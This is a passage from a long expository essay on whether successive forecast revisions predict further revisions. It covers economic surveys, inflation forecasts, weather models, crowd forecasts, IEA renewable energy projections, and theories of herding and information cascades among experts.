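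The study is small, and one of its tests conflicts with its main result. When Bakhshi and colleagues compared errors with past revisions, allowing each year its own average error, revisions did predict errors, with slopes of 0.48 and 0.38. They trust the test on revisions more because overlapping errors are harder to adjust for. The estimate from that test is still precise enough to rule out slowness on the scale that Dovern and colleagues found. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 per quarter corresponds to about 0.8 per month if forecasters absorb news at a steady rate, whereas two standard errors above the fund managers' estimate is only 0.2.

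### A relation that comes and goes

All these estimates are averages over a period, and forecasters may have changed during it. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimate that US forecasters absorbed news faster and faster through the volatile 1970s and early 1980s, were quickest around 1983–84, and then slowed down as the economy became calmer. They also estimate that forecasters became quicker after a few quarters of recession and showed hardly any slowness after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Coibion and Gorodnichenko argue that people pay more attention to the economy when it is changing a lot.

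This would suggest that policymakers should expect momentum mainly in quiet times. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, doubt that there is any stable rule. (REH is the rational expectations hypothesis, which assumes that people's forecasts make the best use of their information.) They ran Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression separately for 24 members of the US survey, from 1969 to 2014, and found that the coefficients shifted at various points. Theories in which forecasters are always too slow, or always overreact, assume that the relation stays the same. Frydman and Stillwagon argue that the economy changes in ways nobody can foresee, and that forecasters change their methods in response.

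Frydman and the economist Morten Tabor later studied the survey's average forecasts, and Tabor describes the results in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*. They estimated $\beta$ at 1.12 for the 1970s, close to Coibion and Gorodnichenko's figure for the whole period. For the 160 quarters from 1980 to 2019 it was only 0.07, which means forecasters gave new information 93% of its proper weight. When Frydman and Tabor used an algorithm to find when the relation changed, the slope was clearly positive only from the spring of 1972 to the start of 1974. If they are right, Coibion and Gorodnichenko's slope of 1.23 comes mostly from one episode half a century ago.

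The 1970s estimate has a standard error of 0.60, so the gap between the two periods is only about 1.7 standard errors, and chance could explain it. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter by Tabor, summarises a recent paper in which Stillwagon looked for breaks in the same survey's forecasts from 1969 to 2016. He found that the average forecast underreacted only after 1999, and that the breaks coincided with changes in the leadership of the Federal Reserve. The three analyses agree that forecasters' slowness has varied, but not on when it was greatest. An official correcting an inflation forecast in 2005 would have made a large adjustment using Stillwagon's estimates and almost none using Frydman and Tabor's.

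Even a real pattern need not mean that forecasters are making a mistake they could fix. A central bank might sometimes tolerate high inflation and sometimes fight it. While it tolerates inflation, sensible forecasters allow for the chance that it will soon change course, so their forecasts are too low until it does. Their errors may then go the other way. Hajdini and Kurmann (2022), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, show that even fully informed, rational forecasters in such an economy will seem to go through waves of underreaction and overreaction, and they found such waves in survey data. In the 2024 version, they conclude that predictable errors alone cannot prove that forecasters are irrational. The rational learning that Farmer and colleagues described has a similar effect. In both cases, a policymaker could not have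 counted on the pattern beforehand, even though an analyst can measure it afterwards.

Studies of other forecasts also suggest that inefficiency varies over time. Chocobar, Claeys and Poplawski‐Ribeiro examined forecasts of government budget balances in four rich countries from 1993 to 2023. Over the whole period the forecasters failed the usual tests, but this was because they had been too pessimistic after sudden shocks such as the financial crisis and the pandemic. Nordhaus found oil-price forecasts, among others, to be inefficient, but *Testing the efficiency of oil price forecast revisions in times of COVID-19* reports that forecasters have since mostly revised independently of their past revisions, even through the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

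### The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023

When high inflation returned, forecasters at first looked very slow to react. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2021, US professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.2% over the next year, and it turned out to be 7.3%. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) reports that most surveys and institutions began to raise their forecasts for 2021 only in the second half of that year, well after prices had begun to surge. The Congressional Budget Office's forecasts for 2021 averaged 2.65% and those of the professional forecasters 3.9%, both well below actual inflation.

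Forecasters did much better once inflation started to fall. In the six quarterly surveys from early 2021 to mid-2022, their forecasts for the following year were on average 3.9 points too low, and in the next six they were only 0.2 points too high. *Deep-$\pi^*$* also reports the errors of a simple statistical model that predicts inflation from its own recent past. The model's forecasts were on average 1.5 points too low during the rise and 1.3 points too high during the fall, so it did much better than the professionals in the first period and much worse in the second. Anyone who kept adding a margin to the professionals' forecasts because they had reacted too slowly during the rise would have made those forecasts worse from the second half of 2022.

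Central banks made similar errors. The *Dispatch* describes an official evaluation of Sweden's central bank, by Morten Ravn and Carolyn Wilkins, which found that in 2021 and 2022 the bank kept forecasting a return to 2% while inflation kept climbing. Virtually every major central bank made large errors in the same direction over many quarters. But the errors all came from one worldwide surge, so they are weak evidence of how central banks will behave after the next shock. Frydman and Tabor do find a significantly positive slope for the US survey in 2020 and 2021, but they have only eight quarters of data and warn against reading much into it.

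*Beating the "Pros" with a Semi-structural Model of their own Inflation Forecasts* (Alves, Areosa and Carvalho, 2026) estimates that the weight US forecasters keep on their old inflation forecast, $1-G$, is about zero for the quarter just ended and 0.81 for forecasts more than two quarters ahead. When Alves and colleagues used their model to correct the professionals' forecasts from 2006 to 2023, they cut the average squared error by about half for the current quarter but gained nothing at longer horizons, even though the estimated weights might suggest making the largest corrections there. In their theory, a correction helps only when forecasters disagree with one another enough, but not too much.

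### The estimates side by side

The last column puts most of these results on a common scale by converting each slope $\beta$ into $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$, the share of the last revision that forecasters can be expected to repeat in the next. The forecasters revised quarterly or nearly so, except for the fund managers, who revised monthly.

| Field | Horizon | Sign | Size ($\lambda$) |
|---|---|---|---|
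| Economy, energy and oil prices (Nordhaus) | Successive forecasts of one event | Positive in 50 of 51 tests | No single figure |
| US inflation, 1969–2010 (Coibion and Gorodnichenko) | Current quarter and next three | Positive | 0.55 |
| US inflation, 1970s (Frydman and Tabor) | Up to a year | Positive, just short of significant | 0.53 |
| US inflation, 1980–2019 (Frydman and Tabor) | Up to a year | Close to zero | 0.07 |
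| US inflation, by horizon (Alves and colleagues) | Past quarter to a year ahead | Positive, rising with horizon | 0 to 0.81 |
| Growth in 36 countries, average forecast (Dovern and colleagues) | Up to 16 months | Positive | 0.5 |
| Growth in 36 countries, individual forecasters (Dovern and colleagues) | Up to 16 months | Positive | 0.2 |
| US unemployment in 2010 and 2011, Federal Reserve (Arai) | Up to three years | Positive | 0.53 and 0.48 |
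| US inflation, Federal Reserve (Arai) | Up to three years | Mostly no clear link | No single figure |
| UK inflation, fund managers (Bakhshi and colleagues) | Up to two years | Slightly negative, not significant | −0.06 |

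## Does the pattern hold in weather, crowd and energy forecasts?

Economists' average forecasts tend to repeat part of their last revision, but some forecasts are made differently. Weather services recalculate the coming days' weather several times a day, forecasting websites publish the median of their members' entries, and energy agencies may keep the same assumptions for years. Weather forecasts show hardly any momentum and sometimes reverse, while the best-known energy projections rose year after year for about two decades.

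### Weather models

A weather model is a computer program that uses the laws of physics to calculate future weather from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. Weather services rerun the model every 6 or 12 hours with newer observations, and call each run a cycle. By Thursday evening, a forecaster has several forecasts for Saturday afternoon. If they gave 10°C, then 12°C, then 14°C, should she tell the public 14°C or extend the trend to 16°C?

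A forecaster who follows the rule of thumb called d(prog)/dt would lean towards 16°C, because under that rule a trend across successive forecasts of the same moment is more likely than not to continue. "Prog" is short for prognosis, meaning a forecast chart, and d/dt is the calculus notation for a rate of change.

The pattern could plausibly hold in weather forecasts. Observations don't cover the whole atmosphere, so each cycle starts from the previous cycle's short-range forecast and corrects it with new measurements. Colin, in *Practical Applications of Extrapolated dProg/dt in AWIPS*, suggests that these corrections may never be complete. Part of an old error would then carry over into the next cycle, and the forecast would move gradually towards the right answer, as an economist's does if she gives news too little weight.

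Colin, a forecaster at the US National Weather Service, tried the idea on 124 cycles of the Eta model, which covers North America, from July and August 2001. He blended two forecasts of the same moment made 12 hours apart:

$$a\,F_{\text{new}} + (1-a)\,F_{\text{old}} = F_{\text{new}} + (a-1)\,(F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}}).$$

If $a$ is 1, the blend equals the newer forecast. If $a$ is above 1, the blend continues the trend, so an old value of 3, a new value of 5 and an $a$ of 2 give 7. If $a$ is below 1, the blend reverses part of the last change. Like $\lambda$ in Nordhaus's regression, $a-1$ is the share of the last revision that one should expect to see again.

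For each cycle, Colin found the $a$ that would have brought the blend closest to the atmospheric state from which the model later started. In forecasts of upper-air pressure patterns over the United States, the best $a$ opposed the change from the 24-hour to the 12-hour forecast in at least 120 of the 124 cycles. The best blend was typically about five-eighths the newer forecast and three-eighths the older, which makes $\lambda$ about −0.4. For temperatures about 3 km up, opposing the change was best in about 105 of the 124 cycles.

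The blend beat the newer pressure forecast by only about 5%, even with the best $a$ for each cycle, which nobody can know beforehand. With the average $a$, the improvement was much smaller, and over the western United States 20 of 62 blends did worse than the newer forecast alone. The signal also weakened at longer lead times. Colin concluded that the trends held little information, except that it was usually better to oppose them in the last 12 hours.

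One summer of forecasts from one model is little evidence, and a longer record is hard to collect because weather services keep changing their models. A rule that worked for the 1995 version might fail for the 1998 version. Hamill (2003), in *Evaluating forecasters' rules of thumb*, avoided this problem by running a single "frozen" version of the US medium-range model on past weather, which produced forecasts for January to March of 23 years, or 2,070 days. He checked whether the trend in successive forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 km up helped to correct the latest forecast, and found that extrapolating the trend had little forecast value.

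Hamill also tested whether close agreement between successive forecasts means the latest one is accurate, as forecasters sometimes assume. He found that the amount of agreement gave only a little information about accuracy. An official who trusts a forecast because it has stopped changing is making the same assumption. Hamill tested one variable in one season with a coarse model, so his results don't rule out useful trends elsewhere. He thought they were reason enough to check other rules of thumb before using them.

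A rerun model behaves this way because each new cycle starts from newer measurements, and whatever they show goes into the whole forecast at once. Nobody adjusts the cycle to stay close to what the weather service published yesterday. Old errors that survive make revisions more likely to continue in the same direction. But each cycle also picks up new errors from its latest observations, and the next cycle removes many of them, which makes revisions more likely to reverse. The two effects can roughly cancel, and the second was apparently stronger in Colin's last 12 hours.

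Later work at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research applied two tests from economics to the North American Model, using 14 successive forecasts of the same moment, issued six hours apart. One test measures the correlation between successive revisions, and the other counts how often revisions switch between up and down. The forecasts covered temperature, pressure and wind speed in Boston, Chicago, Denver and Los Angeles. No series showed a significant tendency for revisions to continue in the same direction, and revisions to wind forecasts for Los Angeles showed a significant tendency to reverse. With only 13 revisions per series, though, such a test can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or stronger.

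In the same exercise, pressure forecasts for Boston and Chicago drifted, with errors that grew as the date approached, yet their revisions passed both tests. Both tests allow for a steady trend, so a forecast that rises by about the same amount at each revision can pass them even though its next move is easy to predict. This is why Nordhaus's condition requires the constant $\alpha$ to be zero as well as $\lambda$, since checking only the correlation can miss a steady trend.

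### Crowds and markets

Members of Metaculus give probabilities for future events, and the website publishes the median as its community prediction. After Scott Alexander raised the possibility that such forecasts move too slowly, one Metaculus user took about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and checked whether a change on one day predicted the change on the next. The user found the opposite of momentum, as a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next.

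The analyst attributed this to noise. Suppose a question has few forecasters and one of them enters 90% instead of 9%. The median jumps from 40% to 43%, then drops back when the person corrects the mistake, so a revision of +3 points is followed by one of −3. Careless entries and short-lived enthusiasm have a similar effect.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let the published forecast be the crowd's best estimate plus an error $e_t$ that is independent from day to day, and let $n_t$ be the day's real news. The revision is then

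$$r_t = n_t + e_t - e_{t-1}.$$

Today's error enters today's revision with a plus sign and tomorrow's with a minus sign. The correlation between successive revisions is therefore

$$-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_n^2 + 2\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_n^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the news and the error. Without errors it is zero, with errors as large as the news it is −1/3, and with no news at all it is −1/2. So a forecast can tend to reverse even when everybody behind it handles the news perfectly.

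If noise causes the reversals, they should be weaker on questions with many forecasters, because one person's error barely moves a large median. The analyst found that forecasts tended to reverse on questions with few predictions but showed some momentum on those with the most, with a correlation the analyst guessed by eye to be about 0.1. At that rate, a forecast that has risen by 5 points should rise by another half a point the next day, and hardly at all after that. The analyst had to search hard to find even this much momentum and was not convinced that it was real.

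Noise can also hide slow updating, since a crowd that is both noisy and slow may show no correlation between one day's change and the next. Comparing changes two or more days apart helps, because independent daily errors create correlation only between neighbouring revisions, while the effect of slow updating lasts longer. The analyst compared changes over several such intervals and still found only slight momentum in large questions. This agrees with Augenblick and Rabin's result that individual forecasters of geopolitical events changed their forecasts too much rather than too little.

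The choice of scale matters in such tests. A rational forecast has an expected change of zero when measured as a probability $p$, but generally not when converted to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as statisticians often do. If a forecast of 80% is equally likely to go to 70% or 90%, its expected change is zero, but its log-odds rise from 1.39 to an average of 1.52. An analyst working in log-odds could mistake this rise for sluggish updating.

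Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have a different predictable error. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of the markets Kalshi and Polymarket, reports that political prices are often too close to 50%. The size of this error varies with the subject, the time left and trade size, so a user can't apply the same correction to every price.

Suppose political events priced at 70% happen 76% of the time. A contract at 70% should then gain 6 points on average by the time the outcome is known, whether it rose from 60% or fell from 80%. The level predicts the next revisions, and the direction adds nothing. Someone who looked only at contracts that had risen to 70% would see them keep rising on average and might mistake this for momentum.

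### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has the best-known record of revising forecasts in one direction. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* projects how much solar power the world will install each year. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes a chart by his colleague Auke Hoekstra that compares these projections with actual installations. In edition after edition, the IEA's central scenario kept annual installations flat at about their current level. Installations then grew quickly, and the IEA raised its starting point to the new figure and again projected flat installations from there.

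This method almost automatically produces a run of revisions in one direction. Suppose the world installs 100 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity this year, and that amount grows by 30% a year. The flat-line projection for 2030 is 100 GW in this year's edition, 130 GW in the next, then 169 and 220. The revisions are +30, +39 and +51 GW, each 1.3 times the one before, so $\lambda$ is above 1, which slow updating alone can't produce. The flat line also falls further behind actual installations every year.

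The flat lines came from how the IEA treated policy. Koomey explains that the central scenario, then called the New Policies Scenario, assumed that governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired. In the Current Policies Scenario the policies lapsed on schedule, and in the Sustainable Development Scenario governments adopted stronger ones. In the 2017 edition, projected annual installations in 2040 were almost twice as high under New Policies as under Current Policies, and roughly doubled again under Sustainable Development. Koomey infers that the IEA treated policy as the main, and perhaps the only, driver of solar power.

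These projections were arguably not forecasts. A scenario describes what will happen if governments behave in a certain way, so if they then do more, the projection can turn out too low without anyone having made a mistake. The martingale condition applies to expected values, and the IEA had not presented these figures as expected values. On this reading, the run of revisions reflects how often governments raised their ambitions.

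I think this defence explains some of the revisions but not the flat lines, and Koomey's objections show why. The cost of solar panels has historically fallen by 20–25% each time the total number ever produced doubles. If the world has 500 GW and adds 100 GW a year, the total will double twice in 15 years, to 2,000 GW. Panels would then cost 36–44% less, and it would be odd if annual purchases didn't rise. Koomey also asks why growth should stop as soon as a scenario begins, when the scenario keeps the policies that had supported that growth for a decade. He suspects the IEA's model contains arbitrary limits on wind and solar power, like those he and his colleagues found in a US government model.

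The IEA's other annual publication, on renewable energy, does contain forecasts, and for several years they rose too. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) compares three editions' forecasts for 2022 to 2026. The 2020 edition forecast that the world would add 1,092 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds, the 2021 edition 1,496 GW, and the 2022 edition about 1,920 GW. The IEA attributed the last increase to the energy crisis and to the policies that governments adopted after Russia invaded Ukraine, which forecasters could not have been expected to include in 2021.

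The IEA's latest numbers imply that even the third figure was much too low. *IEA Forecast Puts Global Renewable Capacity Short of 2030 Goal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agency expects nearly 4,800 GW of additions from 2026 to 2031, 57% more than in the previous six years, so the world added about 3,050 GW from 2020 to 2025. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that annual additions had set a record for 21 years in a row and that the IEA expects 733 GW in 2026. Since additions grew every year, the last four of the six years must account for at least two-thirds of the 3,050 GW. Adding the 2026 forecast gives at least 2,750 GW for the five years that the IEA had put at 1,920 GW. After two large upward revisions, the forecast was still too low by about twice as much as it had just risen.

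A planner who added a margin to the IEA's renewable capacity forecast because it kept rising would have been right in 2022 but wrong by 2025. In *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*, the IEA lowered its outlook slightly, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China. The IEA's *Renewable electricity* puts the cut at 248 GW, or 5% of the additions expected from 2025 to 2030. The US forecast fell by almost half after the government brought forward the end of tax credits and restricted wind and solar projects on federal land. China's fell by 129 GW because new projects had to compete in auctions instead of receiving fixed prices. But the IEA raised its forecasts for India by almost 10% and for the Middle East and North Africa by 23%.

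News reports made the global cut look much bigger. RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* (2025) put it at 900 GW, the difference between a forecast of 5,500 GW made in 2024 and one of 4,600 GW made in 2025. But the older forecast also counted additions in 2024, and dropping that year accounts for most of the difference. Headwaters Wire's *IEA forecasts almost 4,800 GW of renewable capacity additions through 2031* (2026) gives a higher total than 4,600 GW, which could be mistaken for an upward revision, but it covers a different period, 2026 to 2031.

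Forecasts of total capacity in 2030 are safer to compare because they predict the same quantity. The IEA raised its forecast from 9,530 GW in the 2025 edition to 9,710 GW in the 2026 edition, a year after cutting it. Part of the increase may be because the world built more capacity in 2025 than the IEA had expected.

| What the IEA forecast | Editions | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Revision |
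|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions, 2022–2026 (Gabbatiss) | 2020 to 2021 | 1,092 GW | 1,496 GW | +404 GW |
| Additions, 2022–2026 (Gabbatiss) | 2021 to 2022 | 1,496 GW | 1,920 GW | +424 GW |
| Additions, 2025–2030 (IEA) | 2024 to 2025 | about 4,850 GW | about 4,600 GW | −248 GW |
| Total capacity in 2030 (EconoTimes) | 2025 to 2026 | 9,530 GW | 9,710 GW | +180 GW |

The forecast for China, however, fell again in 2026. Kizhakedath reports a cut of nearly 116 GW, after solar installations there dropped by almost 55% in the first nine months of the year. The 13% in the headline can't refer to the 2,520 GW that the IEA expects China to add by 2031, because 116 GW is less than 5% of that. The IEA knew about the auctions when it made its first cut and expected them to reduce profits, but it seems to have underestimated the effect.

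The research firm BloombergNEF also had this trouble. On 30 November it cut its forecast of the world's solar installations in 2026 from 649 GW to 556 GW, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). It was the firm's third cut of the year, and China accounted for about 73% of it. Because this cut was 14% with only a month of the year left, the firm had clearly not finished adjusting after the first two. But both forecasters misjudged the same Chinese reform, so their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

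### How much of the old forecast survives

The three fields differ in how much of the old forecast goes into the new one. A new weather cycle keeps only a corrected estimate of the atmosphere's state, and trends across cycles are of little use. A crowd's median includes old entries from members who haven't updated their forecasts, which would explain a slight momentum on large questions, where noise is too small to hide it. The IEA's solar scenarios kept a whole assumption from one edition to the next, even as it became less accurate. Average economic forecasts, with a $\lambda$ of around 0.5 in many estimates, fall between the crowds and the scenarios.

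The time between forecasts also matters. A $\lambda$ of 0.1 between daily forecasts fades within a week, before any government could act on it. The IEA publishes once a year, so a run of revisions in the same direction can last through the planning and building of a power grid. A government is therefore most likely to find a useful correction where forecasters publish rarely and keep the same methods, but it also has the fewest past revisions there to estimate one from.

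If a forecasting method changes slowly, its revisions are predictable only while conditions keep moving away from its assumptions in the same direction. Solar power kept outgrowing those assumptions for about two decades, as costs fell and governments added support. Anyone who extrapolated the upward revisions in 2024 would have raised the renewables forecast a year before the IEA cut it by 248 GW. There was no sign in the earlier revisions, nearly all of them upward, of when to stop extrapolating.

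## Why do groups of experts revise slowly, and what does herding add?

Correcting a forecast based on past revisions works only while the cause of the slow revisions persists, so it helps to know that cause. Averaging can make a panel's published forecast adjust slowly even if every member uses her evidence well. Experts may also revise rarely, hold revisions back on purpose, or copy one another. Copying is harder for policymakers to deal with because a run of copied forecasts deserves less weight than it seems to, while the other causes are mostly reasons to expect further revisions in the same direction.

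### How averaging produces a run

Suppose a large panel forecasts sea level on some coast, and the forecast justified by all the evidence shifts from 40 cm to 50 cm. Each expert sees only her own measurement, which equals the justified forecast plus some noise. She moves halfway towards it because noise accounts for half the variance of her surprises. The measurements average 50 cm, so the average forecast rises by 5 cm. The next year's measurements also average 50 cm, and the average forecast rises by 2.5 cm, then by 1.25 cm the year after. In Nordhaus's regression, $\lambda$ would be 0.5. A reader who knows this can expect the initial 5 cm rise to be followed by another 5 cm in total.

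The experts cannot foresee their own revisions, though. Take two whose initial measurements were 54 and 46.

| | Measured 54 | Measured 46 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm |
| New forecast | 47 cm | 43 cm | 45 cm |
| Revision | +7 cm | +3 cm | +5 cm |
| Next revision, on average | +1.5 cm | +3.5 cm | +2.5 cm |

Given her evidence, the expert who measured 54 should forecast 47, and she has no reason to expect her next measurement to be above 47 rather than below it. Someone who sees the average knows more than she does, because the noise in many measurements cancels out. Experts who revised most this year tend to revise least next year. Over many years, this offsets the group's shared tendency to keep revising in the same direction, so each expert's successive revisions are uncorrelated.

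A rational expert keeps giving half weight to each new measurement only if the justified forecast keeps shifting, so that old measurements go out of date. The variance of the yearly shifts also has to be half the variance of the noise. If the justified forecast shifted once and then stayed put, she would give successive measurements weights of a half, a third and a quarter, and the average would rise by 5 cm, then 1.7 cm, then 0.8 cm.

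The example works less well if the panel publishes its average, because every expert can then do the reader's calculation. She sees that the average rose by 5 cm, knows that her colleagues moved halfway, and moves her own forecast to 50 cm. The revisions would then be 5, 5 and 0. So in a published consensus, averaging alone explains only two successive revisions in the same direction. A longer run requires experts who don't see the average, don't know how cautious their colleagues were, or don't make full use of the average. If a consensus drifts for a year while its members can read it, "no one is at fault" is therefore a somewhat generous account.

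### What individual forecasters do

If averaging alone explained why groups revise slowly, individual forecasters' revisions would be uncorrelated. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, they are mostly correlated, though researchers dispute whether individuals react to news too much or too little.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, studied 22 series of forecasts from that survey and from Blue Chip, a survey of large financial institutions. They estimate that individuals react to news about 50% more than they should. In the sea-level example, that would raise the average to 47.5 cm in the first year instead of 45, still short of 50, and then by another 1.25 cm and 0.6 cm over the next two years. The average can still move too slowly because each expert overreacts to her own measurement but doesn't react at all to other people's.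 However, individuals underreacted when forecasting short-term interest rates.

*Overreaction Through Expectation Smoothing* (Bürgi and Ortiz, 2022) ran Nordhaus's regression on the survey's forecasts of economic growth. Individuals who raised their forecast for the next quarter by one point lowered it by 0.26 points, on average, in the following survey, but when the average forecast rose by one point, it rose by another 0.38. For growth two quarters ahead, individuals lowered their forecasts by 0.36 points after a one-point increase, while the average forecast showed no pattern.

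Bürgi and Ortiz attribute the reversals to a survey rule rather than to excitement. The survey requires each forecaster's quarterly figures to agree with her annual one. Suppose she forecasts growth of 2% in every quarter, and the first quarter comes in at 4%. If she keeps her annual forecast at 2%, she has to cut the other three quarters to about 1.3%. When she later raises the annual forecast, she raises those quarters again, and the record shows a cut followed by a rise. Bürgi and Ortiz estimate that this habit accounts for 40% to 80% of the overreaction, depending on the measure. The direct evidence is weaker, since for each point that forecasters added to the current quarter, they took only about 0.02 points off the quarter three ahead.

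Fuhrer studied how forecasters respond to the previous survey's median. Forecasters who were a point above the median for inflation lowered their next forecasts by slightly more than half a point, and he found similar behaviour for unemployment, growth and interest rates. He argues that an efficient forecaster would treat the median as news but would have no reason to close a fixed share of the gap. He interprets the result as strong underreaction to new information.

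That reading is open to question. In the sea-level example, an expert who learns the average should move most of the way to it, because it contains everybody's measurements. An expert who overreacted last quarter would also start far from the median and move back towards it. So forecasters who close the gap might be underreacting, overreacting or learning sensibly from each other. Fuhrer also questions the evidence that individuals overreact, as Clements (2022) summarises in *Forecaster Efficiency, Accuracy and Disagreement*. Fuhrer's objection is that the forecast itself, rather than the latest revision, predicts an individual's error, so high forecasts tend to be too high whether or not the forecaster has just raised them. If so, the usual test does not show that individuals overreact to news. Clements declines to choose between the explanations.

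The dispute over the cause matters to anyone who wants to fix the slowness rather than correct for it. If the slowness comes from averaging, a panel could revise faster by showing its members one another's evidence, but training each of them to reason better would not help.

### Revising rarely

Some forecasters leave their forecasts unchanged for a while. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, followed about 100 forecasters a year on Bloomberg terminals, where users can see everyone's latest forecast of US inflation, its date and the running average. From 2010 to 2019, a forecaster changed her forecast for the year about five times in twelve months, by a quarter of a percentage point each time. Revisions became rarer towards the end of the year, although a new official inflation figure came out each month. The longer a forecaster had gone without revising, the less likely she was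 to revise the next month.

If 43% of forecasters revise in a given month, and each of them takes in all the news, the average forecast moves 43% of the way to its new level in the first month, another 24% in the second and another 14% in the third. The average therefore keeps moving in the same direction for months, even though each forecaster had used all the news available when they last revised. Infrequent updating probably explains less of the slowness in quarterly surveys, since Fuhrer found that few professionals go a whole quarter without taking in new information.

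Baley and Turén argue that a published forecast is not quite what the forecaster believes. In their model she picks a forecast $f$ of inflation $\pi$ each month to keep the following total as small as she can over the year:

$$(f-\pi)^2 + r\,(f-F)^2 + \kappa \ \text{(if she changes } f\text{)}.$$

The first term is her error. The second is her distance from the consensus $F$, and $r$ measures how much she dislikes differing from it. The last is a fixed penalty for changing her mind in public. Forecasters in the model update their private beliefs correctly, but their published forecasts make them appear to overreact to their own information and underreact to everyone else's. A user of such forecasts might do better to ask the experts privately what they now think than to estimate a correction to the published numbers.

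The data are consistent with a pull towards the consensus. Forecasters were more likely to revise when their forecasts were far from the average, and their new forecasts were closer to it. But forecasters would do the same if they were moving towards the average because of the information it contains.

### Three theories of copying, and one test

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how copying can start among people who all reason well. Suppose ten experts take turns saying publicly whether an ice sheet will collapse this century. Both answers are equally likely at the outset, and each expert has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time.

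Anna speaks first and says yes because her evidence favours it. Ben can work out what Anna saw. If his evidence agrees, he says yes, and if it conflicts, the two cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says yes. Carla's evidence favours no, but Anna's yes reflects real evidence and Ben's probably does, so on balance Carla says yes, as she would have whatever her evidence was. Dan realises this, so he learns nothing from Carla's answer and is in the same position she was. Everybody after him says yes as well. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

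Ten experts now agree based on at most two people's evidence. In this set-up, the group settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time. If they had all shared their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong about 10% of the time.

Cascades depend on coarse answers. If Carla gives a probability instead of a yes or no, unfavourable evidence will lower her number, and Dan can tell what she saw. So cascades are more of a worry with votes, categories and rounded ranges than with numerical forecasts. They are also a borderline case of herding, because Carla copies for a good reason. But the people after her add no information, and an outsider who counts their answers doesn't know that.

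Reputation can make experts copy numerical forecasts too. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described the mechanism in 1990 for managers making investments. Some managers are able and others are not, and nobody knows which. Able managers tend to get similar evidence because it partly reflects the truth, while the others get unrelated noise. A manager who disagrees with a colleague therefore looks less able, and being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with others. The second manager to decide may ignore her own evidence and copy the first. A forecaster who values her reputation has the same reason to stay near the consensus and to leave it only when others do.

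Forecasters can also have an incentive to stand apart from the crowd instead of herding. In 2006 Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed forecasting contests in which only the most accurate forecaster wins. A forecaster near the consensus would have to beat many rivals with almost the same number. She does better to exaggerate whatever sets her apart, because she will have fewer rivals if she is right. Contestants then give their private evidence too much weight, so their revisions should tend to reverse.

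Also in 2006, Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati tested which incentive is stronger among stock analysts who forecast company earnings. When an analyst's forecast is above the consensus, earnings should beat it about half the time if she is honest, more than half the time if she has herded by shading it down towards the consensus, and less than half the time if she has exaggerated. The three found that analysts anti-herd, exaggerating their forecasts so that they overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information.

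Analysts compete for clients' attention, so this result is weak evidence about a committee that signs a joint report. But it shows that a consensus forecast can be revised repeatedly in the same direction even when the forecasters are trying to stand out, so herding needs to be tested for in each case. Clements's study of 50 economists is consistent with this. Correcting their forecasts for inefficient use of information made the persistent differences in their accuracy much smaller. Some economists still stood persistently further from the consensus than others, so misuse of information does not fully explain that habit.

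### Ten experts, one piece of evidence

Suppose ten climate scientists raise their estimates of some danger one after another over two years. An official who treats these as ten independent pieces of evidence, each tripling the odds that the danger is real, would move from even odds to $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten scientists were reacting to one dataset, or nine were copying the tenth, she should move only to 3 to 1, or 75% confidence.

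The ten scientists may instead have each concluded years ago, from their own evidence, that the danger was greater than they had said in public, and waited until it was safe to say so. Their revisions would then be late admissions based on ten separate pieces of evidence, and an official who noticed this after the third revision should expect the other seven to follow. She should act before they do, whereas if all ten are echoing one dataset, she should discount the run of revisions.

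Copying and holding back can't be told apart from the published average, but dated individual forecasts can help. Experts who copy tend to move soon after someone prominent does and to land on that person's number, so the spread of forecasts shrinks. Experts who held back will more often land on different numbers, since each had their own evidence, and may go past the latest consensus. The reasons experts give also help. A scientist who cites a colleague's new estimate is probably passing on old evidence, while one who cites measurements from five years ago is probably admitting late what they showed. One who cites this month's measurements may be doing neither. It could also help to compare the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which keeps its members' names private, with Blue Chip, which prints them. If people hold back to protect their reputations, the signed forecasts should be slower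 to change. But banks and other large institutions dominate Blue Chip, so the comparison would have to allow for the different membership.

### The speed of light and the sensitivity of the climate

Physicists have measured the same constants repeatedly, so their records are a good place to look for such behaviour. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared historical measurements and recommended values with later, better ones, and found that physicists had consistently reported margins of error that were too small. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 km/s, give or take 4. The true value is 299,792, so he was off by four times his margin. Several experiments in the 1930s had agreed on a figure about that low, so he had not been careless.

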